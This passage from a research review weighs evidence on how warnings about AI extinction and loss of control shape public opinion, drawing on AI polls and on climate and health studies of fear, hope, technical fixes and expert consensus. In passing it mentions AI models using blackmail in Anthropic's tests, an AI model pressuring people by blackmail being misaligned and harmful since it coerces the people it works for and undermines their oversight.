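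Hoes says in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems. Critics of extinction warnings could accept this and keep most of their objection, which is mainly that the warnings distract politicians rather than survey respondents.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring action. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans judged which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages per theme. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the strongest and the weakest. Jobs ranked highest and children also did well, while existential risk ranked last overall. It was worst or second worst in most demographic groups,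 although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

This method only ranks the themes against each other. One theme has to come last even if all 18 messages would have moved people to protest, and the study had no control group that saw no message. Each theme's average also depends on just three sentences, and one odd sentence about an AI therapist pulled the mental-health average well down.

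People in focus groups cared a lot about jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is low perceived efficacy, and it suggests that a message can be the most popular without leading anyone to write to a representative. The overall result supports Trippenbach and colleagues' preference for mobilising the public around everyday harms, but they also report this finding, which complicates it.

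### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, American news outlets gave heavy coverage to AI leaders' warnings. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked people before and after the coverage whether AI would do more harm than good, or more good than harm, in their day-to-day lives. Comparing the results is at best an informal test of how the warnings affected public opinion.

| Poll published | More harm | More good | No opinion |
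|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

Opinion had become more negative months before the warnings and then stayed about the same. The March poll has a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's is similar, the change between the two polls could range from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three.

Even if the responses hadn't changed at all, that wouldn't show that the warnings had no effect. The question covers only daily life, and the opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans could cancel out in the total. Much else happened in those six months, including the Hugging Face breach, and there is no comparison group of Americans who missed the news.

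In March, 38% of Americans were "very concerned" about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll again found 38% "very concerned" in September, but the later question was about threats to human survival, so these figures aren't directly comparable either.

The share of people who named AI as an extinction risk without being prompted did rise that year. The Existential Risk Observatory regularly asks people on Prolific to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. In an earlier wave of 300 people, 24% named AI or something like it. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the figure had reached 34% by the end of August 2026. If the later wave was about as large, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Its author suspects that faster AI progress and the "rogue AI summer" caused the rise, but describes this as a feeling. The September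 warnings can't have caused it, because they came later.

In Quinnipiac's polling, the share of people expecting more harm from AI rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share saying that government does too little to regulate it rose by only five, from 69% to 74%. When about three-quarters of people already want more regulation, a text shown in an experiment has little room to raise support. Experimenters would learn more by asking about measures that require people to give something up.

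### What the texts left out

The table sets out what each experiment told people and what it then measured.

| Experiment | What the texts conveyed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Danger, plus technical difficulty in Russell's excerpt | Beliefs about risk and control |
| Hou and colleagues, language models | Technical difficulty, along with growing capability | Beliefs about control, testing and AI's effect on society |
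| Hou and colleagues, warnings | Danger | The same beliefs |
| AI Impacts | Mostly danger, with one prediction that alignment will fail | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Danger | Estimated chance of extinction, awareness and some views on government |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Catastrophe, present harms or benefits | Concern |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Several kinds of harm | Which message people say would make them act |

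None of these experiments isolated the effect of beliefs about solvability, which would require telling some people that control is achievable and others that it isn't, while keeping the danger the same. None measured support for spending on safety research either, so they can't show whether bad news about alignment eventually lowers that support.

Most of the texts were also short, and the researchers usually asked their questions straight afterwards. The Existential Risk Observatory didn't measure how long the effects it found lasted, though it cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. Hou and colleagues found no effect of wording in a single sitting, but they note that a phrase might have an effect after many repetitions.

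Online panels can also be politically unrepresentative. A commenter on the Observatory's first study noted that Prolific's American users are unusually liberal and educated, with 74% having voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. This may have mattered little when the study came out, but the parties have since moved apart on AI, so a message that works on such a sample could easily fail or backfire with Trump voters.

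The WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI is the closest any of these studies comes to good news about a technical fix. Field chose it as the neutral baseline, and about 22 experts read it.

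## What climate and health research shows about hope, fear and technical fixes

Researchers who study health and climate messages have come much closer than AI researchers to testing what people do when told that a danger can or can't be solved. They have studied messages about cigarettes, vaccines, carbon emissions and schemes to block sunlight. Their results bear on several disputes about AI, including whether alarm makes people act or give up, and whether news of a promising fix makes them stop demanding rules.

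### Fear and the sense that something can be done

The best-known theory of frightening messages is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. It describes what a person does with such a message, step by step:

1. They judge the threat. How bad would it be, and could it happen to them? If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message.
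2. If the threat seems real, they feel afraid and judge the recommended action. Would it work, and could they carry it out?
3. If they think so, they deal with the danger, for example by giving up smoking.
4. If they don't, they deal with the fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny the risk or turn against whoever raised it.

According to this model, a warning that AI will escape human control should motivate people to act only if they think somebody can prevent it. Once the threat seems greater than their ability to deal with it, a more vivid warning should make them less likely to act.

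Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested this and several rival theories by combining 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with a comparison group. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was d = 0.29, meaning that the groups' averages differed by 0.29 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who saw the message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

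As Witte predicted, frightening messages worked better when they included a statement that the recommended action would work or that people could carry it out. But contrary to the rest of the prediction, messages without such a statement had no harmful effect on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear backfired.

Hopeless warnings about AI may still be harmful. People who read a lung cancer leaflet that doesn't mention quitting know anyway that smokers can quit. Leaving out the remedy is very different from saying that none exists, which few health campaigns have any reason to do.

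In the more detailed results, messages that stressed the reader's own risk, rather than the severity of the outcome, improved intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. Extinction warnings mostly stress severity, which could be one reason they did worse than warnings about jobs when Trippenbach's team asked Americans what would make them act. Fear also worked better for one-time actions than for repeated ones, so it may be better at getting signatures on a petition than at sustaining a campaign.

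*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which some health psychologists, led by Gerjo Kok, argue that fear works only in very rare cases because it makes people defensive. Many studies measure only what people say, not what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured behaviour. In that study, adding a frightening text and picture to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated. *Misinformation lingers in memory* recounts an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to promote vaccination, instead strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

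Research on collective action should be a better guide to AI than research on smoking, because smokers can quit on their own, while controlling AI takes governments and companies. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 short climate messages or to no message. They then gave everyone chances to act, such as signing a petition or writing a letter that the researchers delivered to a representative.

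The most consistently effective message described successful climate campaigns and told people that taking part would make them happier. It raised public advocacy, such as sharing a video or committing to attend a march, by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by 6. Follow-up analyses suggested that it had its effect mostly by strengthening the belief that collective action works, and partly through pleasant feelings. A message that paired frightening forecasts with possible solutions was less effective, although under Witte's model that combination should work well.

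Madalina Vlasceanu, who led the project with Danielle Goldwert, told The Stanford Daily that she had long assumed "you would need to scare people into action" (*Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds*, 2026). She now thinks this doesn't work for collective action. That may be slightly too strong, because another of the more effective messages had a negative subject, what climate change costs ordinary households, though it also told people that they could win larger victories by acting together.

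Goldwert and colleagues found no remaining effects after two weeks, but only about a quarter of the participants came back, too few to establish whether the effects had faded. A different message, which presented climate action as patriotic, increased letter-writing the most. Its odds ratio of 1.27 implies that the share of people writing letters rose from 41% to about 47%. An AI campaign seeking letters to legislators would therefore need to test how many letters each message produces, since the message that does best on a general index of activism might not produce the most letters.

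### Good news and gloom

Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested how people responded to the news that global carbon emissions had not grown in 2014, for the first time in 40 years. Some commentators at the time thought that gloomy messages were wearing people out. In the main experiment, summarised by the climate blog Desdemona Despair, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral text about progress in cutting emissions. Those who read the optimistic text felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help than those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic text was also expected to make people feel more able to change things, but it did not.

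The different good news in the two texts may explain why this result seems to conflict with the success of Goldwert's upbeat message. Hornsey and Fielding told people that the problem was growing more slowly, while Goldwert and colleagues told them that campaigns like the ones they could join had succeeded. An announcement that this year's AI models behave better than last year's resembles Hornsey and Fielding's emissions text, and it could easily make people complacent. An account of how Jan Leike's team got rid of blackmail in Anthropic's tests also shows that effort works, so it might do less damage to support for research.

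*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of gloomy messages, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned people to do one of 11 short exercises or to read a passage from a literary text. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Afterwards, participants could plant real trees by working through up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task.

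| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy message | Best result from any exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to share climate information online | Up 12.1% | The gloomy message itself |
| Support for climate policies | No fall on average, but a fall among people with low or moderate belief in climate change | Up 2.6%, from writing a letter to a child about the future |
| Trees planted | Fewer | No exercise increased planting |

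Both sides of the argument about gloom can therefore claim some support, depending on whether they care more about sharing or effort. The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so people may have run out of patience. But Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time and still found that some exercises reduced planting. They suggest that bad news may have made planting a few trees seem futile.

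The fall in policy support among doubters is the more worrying result for AI campaigners, because doubters are the people a campaign most needs to persuade. In this study, people in general shared gloomy messages the most, so a campaigner who counted only shares would miss the loss of support.

Specialists aren't good at predicting these effects either. In a linked forecasting experiment, neither academics nor members of the public predicted the effects on tree planting better than simple rules such as "nothing will work". This result is a reason to doubt both ControlAI and its critics, who are fairly confident about which AI messages succeed.

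In an older experiment, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer varied solvability directly by pairing dire climate messages with either an optimistic or a pessimistic account of possible solutions. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) summarises the 2011 results as showing that the dire messages reduced scepticism about climate change when paired with the optimistic account and increased it when paired with the pessimistic one. Both effects appeared only among people who strongly believed that the world is just. Presumably an unsolvable catastrophe conflicted with that belief, so they became more sceptical that the catastrophe was real.

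If the result carried over to AI, telling such people that nobody can control superintelligence would make them doubt the danger rather than demand a ban. But influential findings in this field have held up poorly when retested. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) ran five replication studies of three highly cited strategies and found only limited evidence that they persuade anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six affected several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations.

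### Hearing that technology might fix it

Some climate scientists propose removing carbon dioxide from the air, or cooling the planet by spraying particles that reflect sunlight. Their critics worry about moral hazard, people's tendency to take more risk when they feel protected. If people hear that a machine may clean up the carbon, they may see less reason to stop emitting it. The equivalent worry about AI is that people who hear about promising alignment research will stop supporting regulation.

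Victoria Campbell-Arvai, Kim Wolske and two colleagues gave 984 American adults information about different forms of carbon removal. Learning about some of them indirectly lowered support for cutting emissions by making climate change seem less threatening. The same four researchers later found that discussing carbon removal did not limit support for climate policy (Ford School, *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support*).

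The opposite reaction also occurs. In 2016 Christine Merk and colleagues found that Germans who learned about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere were willing to pay more to offset their emissions. They may have inferred that the problem must be bad if experts were seriously considering something so drastic. A more recent experiment with 2,509 Americans fits this explanation. A balanced description of the technique didn't change average support for cutting emissions, but it increased concern about global warming and made people less confident that technology alone would solve it.

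Merk and Wagner showed messages to about 340,000 people on Facebook and measured whether they supported a large environmental charity, instead of using questionnaires. Mentioning carbon removal or solar geoengineering usually did little or nothing to raise or lower support. The exceptions involved extreme messages.

How strongly a message promises a technical fix probably matters more than whether it mentions one. In a 2019 study by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues, support for cutting emissions fell when a description of solar geoengineering suggested that "we wouldn't have to do much more". A more moderate description of the same technology had no such effect. If the same is true of AI, saying that "researchers have made progress on some alignment problems" would not reduce support for regulation, but saying that "alignment is basically solved" could.

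Olaf Corry (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions*, an online discussion of the experiment on 2,509 Americans, finds the small effects unsurprising. But he calls it "a huge leap" to conclude that moral hazard is no reason to discourage research on solar geoengineering, because public opinion may not determine whether governments cut emissions. This objection applies at least as strongly to AI, since a company could delay a law by telling ministers that its safety team has the problem under control, even if voters weren't persuaded.

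### Disliking the remedy and doubting the problem

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested whether disliking a remedy makes people doubt the problem. In one experiment, Americans read the same scientific forecast of warming this century, paired with one of two proposed responses. As Duke Today reports in *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast when the response was government regulation, and 55% accepted it when the response relied on the free market. Liberals who favoured gun control similarly played down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

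Another possible reason for the gap is that readers distrusted the author rather than disliked the tax, because a text that recommends a carbon tax sounds as if a political opponent wrote it. Either way, people who would accept a warning about AI that ends with a call for research could reject the same warning if it ends with a call for a ban.

In later climate research, Voelkel and colleagues found that the persuasiveness of their ten messages varied little between parties, which suggests that most ordinary messages don't provoke a strong partisan reaction. This doesn't refute Campbell and Kay, who changed the remedy and kept the evidence the same.

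Solution aversion could affect AI experts as well as voters. Many AI researchers would lose their projects, and perhaps their jobs, in a long pause, which would give them a motive to think that control is easier than it is.

### Telling people what experts agree on

In the gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden developed with colleagues, the "gateway" is people's perception of how far climate scientists agree. Many people underestimate this agreement, and correcting them should make them more likely to believe that climate change is real and caused by humans, and to worry about it. Those changes should in turn increase support for public action.

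*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) gave some of its 10,527 participants the standard message that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Beforehand, participants had guessed about 85% on average. The effects became smaller the further an outcome was from the content of the message:

| Outcome | Effect (d) |
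|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02, which could be zero |

The researchers measured only direct effects, not whether one change led to the next, so this was not a full test of the model. Some American studies have reported an indirect effect on policy support through such a chain of changes. But if that chain exists, very little of the original effect seems to reach policy support in one sitting. The message did not backfire among people on the political right, who corrected their estimates slightly more than others did, apparently because they had started further from the truth.

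Adding that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis had no further effect on belief, worry or policy support. People already knew roughly how many experts thought so, and the researchers suspect that 88% may not have been convincing enough, since even a little visible dissent can weaken such a message.

That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to do the same with AI. Only about 57% of the AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey called alignment harder than other AI problems, so most readers would take a message reporting that figure as a sign that experts disagree. It also isn't clear whether the public overestimates or underestimates how worried experts are about AI. Correcting people who think nearly all AI researchers expect catastrophe would make them calmer.

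According to ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages*, the most effective of Voelkel's messages combined the consensus on climate change with a warning about fake debates meant to undermine it. The debate about AI control is genuine, so a similar warning about AI would mislead people. Even for climate change, *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that the most influential message moved beliefs by only a few percentage points.

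A narrower claim might work better. For example, Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt agree that nobody has tested present methods on systems far beyond human ability. Most other experts might accept this too, although no survey has asked them. Open disagreement among experts might not reduce support for regulation. It suggests that AI's consequences are hard to predict, and Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents who thought they were hard to predict leaned more towards safety-first rules.

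### What carries over to AI

The finding that probably applies best to AI is that a message can change what people think or say without changing what they support or do. Studies of vaccines, tree planting, donations and expert consensus have found this, so it's unlikely to depend on the subject. In the 27-country test, the effect on policy support was a fifth to a third as large as the effect on the two beliefs about climate change. In Hou's experiment, the effect on beliefs about losing control was 0.37 points. If the same ratio held there, support for regulation would rise by about 0.1 points. This is only a rough estimate, because the effect on policy support in the climate test could be zero.

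AI messages could have larger effects than this because many people are hearing about loss of control over AI for the first time. The consensus message worked better on people who hadn't heard it before, and Vlasceanu's participants already believed strongly in climate change, averaging about 86 out of 100. But support for AI rules is already so high that it has little room to rise.

The evidence on efficacy is harder to apply to AI. Climate campaigners can point to wind farms, which already reduce emissions, but there is no proven method for controlling superintelligence that only needs funding. Restrictions would clearly work if they were enforced, because a system that nobody builds can't escape control. Witte's model therefore suggests that people who are afraid of uncontrollable AI will ask for a pause or a ban before a larger research budget. The numerical model of demand for policy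 gives a similar result without involving fear. People who doubt that governments could enforce a ban would not have this outlet for their fear.

Research on technical fixes applies only partly to AI because the fix and the policy are less separate there. Governments can close coal plants without carbon removal, but many proposed AI rules would require developers to show that they can control their systems. News of progress in alignment could make such a rule look more practical as well as less urgent, and the climate experiments can't show which effect would be larger. Overselling is probably a greater danger in AI because the companies that announce progress on alignment also sell the models.

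Climate research is least helpful on how people react when told that a problem can't be solved, because climate campaigners seldom say so. Feinberg and Willer's experiment is the main exception, but it measured belief in climate change rather than support for any policy. The comparison may also be misleading, because everyone would have to live with unsolvable climate change, whereas people can still decide not to build superintelligence if controlling it is impossible. A message that sounds hopeless to a safety researcher could therefore strike a voter as a simple argument for a ban.
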